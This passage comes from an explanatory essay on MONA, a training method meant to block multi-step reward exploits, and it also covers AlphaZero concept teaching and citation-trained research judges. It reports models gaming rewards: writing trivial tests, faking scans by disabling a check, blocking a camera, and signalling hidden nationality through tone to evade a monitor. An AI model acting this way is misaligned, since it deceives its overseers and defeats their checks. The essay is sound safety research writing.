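|---|---|---|---|
| Load the van as usual | 100 | 100 | 100 |
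| Switch off the scanners' location check | 95 | 200 | 0 |
| Spend half an hour repacking the van around a trolley | 90 | 120 | 120 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach the program to switch off the location check, because it could then scan the whole van at the depot and score 200. MONA would teach it to load the van as usual, because that action has the highest forecast. This works as long as the overseer sees no benefit in switching off the check, even if the overseer doesn't suspect fraud.

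For the same reason, MONA blocks the trolley round. The overseer would see repacking as half an hour spent making room for something useless. The program might try it during training and deliver 120 parcels, but MONA would not reward the decision to repack for the extra 20. In AlphaGo Zero's training, by contrast, good results from an unlikely move made the program more likely to choose it next time.

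A wrong forecast can also lead MONA to reinforce the exploit. If the overseer thought that switching off the check would speed up scanning, and raised the forecast for that step to 105, MONA would reinforce the step. The false scans would then earn 200 points immediately, so MONA would reinforce them too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address single-step exploits. They also prove that it removes the incentive to influence later situations and rewards, but not the incentive to mislead the overseer who makes the forecast.

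### MONA's experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A language model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the task well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For example, if the task was to recognize prime numbers, it could test only primes and then write a program that always answered "yes."

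This earned a high training reward, but the programs did badly on separate tests. MONA used the same rewards, and its only change was to stop the program's reward from influencing how the model wrote its tests. The model then earned a lower training reward but wrote better programs. The restriction improved real performance because the plan it ruled out was an exploit.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

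With ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone, without the monitor detecting it. It described the same income and expenses favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as well as the permitted information allowed. Changing an applicant's nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but made little difference to the MONA model's.

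The protection disappeared when forecasts depended on results. In one test, the researchers gave each rewritten application to an unchanging copy of the model and used the result of its decision as the forecast. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the copy.

Developers therefore have to trade safety against the agent's ability to surpass its overseer. The safest option is to forecast a step's usefulness as if the overseer would finish the plan, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. If the overseer instead assumes the agent will continue, the agent can still surpass people who recognize good plans more easily than they invent them. The overseer could also consult better forecasters, for example through a prediction market. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality signal might correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward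 the exploit. If the overseer uses the real outcome in place of a forecast, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a program trained with MONA would struggle to learn a move like AlphaGo's 37th, and might never learn it, because human experts were surprised that the move was good. In January 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' exploits.

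Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to measure lost performance in a small simulated world. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can exploit the setup by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to the exploit 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect forecasts led to the intended behavior 99.9% of the time and never to the exploit. Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with ones a model had learned from examples. The best run also had no exploits, but it showed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time.

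Most of that loss may come from short training, since Heath's best run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The simulated world contains no good plan that the overseer would underestimate, so neither study measures how many improvements like the trolley round MONA would suppress.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

In the parcel example, MONA would choose the trolley if someone explained the round to the overseer and the forecast rose from 90 to 120. How much good behavior MONA suppresses therefore depends partly on whether overseers can learn to recognize behavior that no person has demonstrated.

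Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that correspond to plans over several moves, which they call concepts. They kept the concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples.

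Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated some of these concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four grandmasters improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each saw only 12 to 16 positions per stage, and their percentages correspond to a combined total of about 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. One concept involved provoking a small weakness near the opponent's king, which allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later for a lasting advantage. One grandmaster found none of four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

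The study had no comparison group, and the final positions may have been easier than the earlier ones. Some lessons failed. One player found AlphaZero's move in a position before the lesson but missed its move in a later position based on the same concept. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps out of habit. Because the researchers had discarded concepts that another program couldn't learn, the results provide little evidence about AlphaZero's least teachable ideas.

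Even so, they suggest that experts can learn to understand some moves that are foreign to human play. An overseer has an easier task than these players, who had to find the moves themselves. But the grandmasters had good reason to trust AlphaZero, because it had learned from the results of its games. A model trained on human approval, like the ones Wen and colleagues studied, might teach an overseer to accept its mistakes.

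### Judges of research ideas

Research ideas have no equivalent of winning a game, but citations give some indication of which ideas other scientists found useful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a judge. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They gave the judge the titles and abstracts and rewarded it for picking the more cited paper.

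Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers published after the training period and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had received better review scores. The improvement remained in comparisons between papers on similar topics or linked to the same researcher, so the model had learned more than which subjects and authors are popular.

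Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train models that propose research. Given a highly cited paper, a model wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's share of wins became its reward. Three other language models compared the trained models' ideas with the untrained model's ideas. The larger trained model won 81.5% of these comparisons. Training with an untrained judge produced a 73.0% win rate, so the citation data explain only part of the gain.

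One idea concerned the limits of reinforcement learning described earlier. When asked for a follow-up to *The Invisible Leash?*, the model proposed a bonus for reasoning that differs from the original model's usual approaches but still looks promising. The suggestion is sensible, but it does not include a way to tell which unusual approaches are promising, and Tong and colleagues did not test any of the proposed ideas experimentally.

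The training does not directly reward the judge for favoring originality, so an original paper scores well only if it shares features with papers that people cited. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first, and they list better recognition of distinctive ideas as future work. Because such papers are rare, high average accuracy could hide this weakness, as with the Auditor described earlier.
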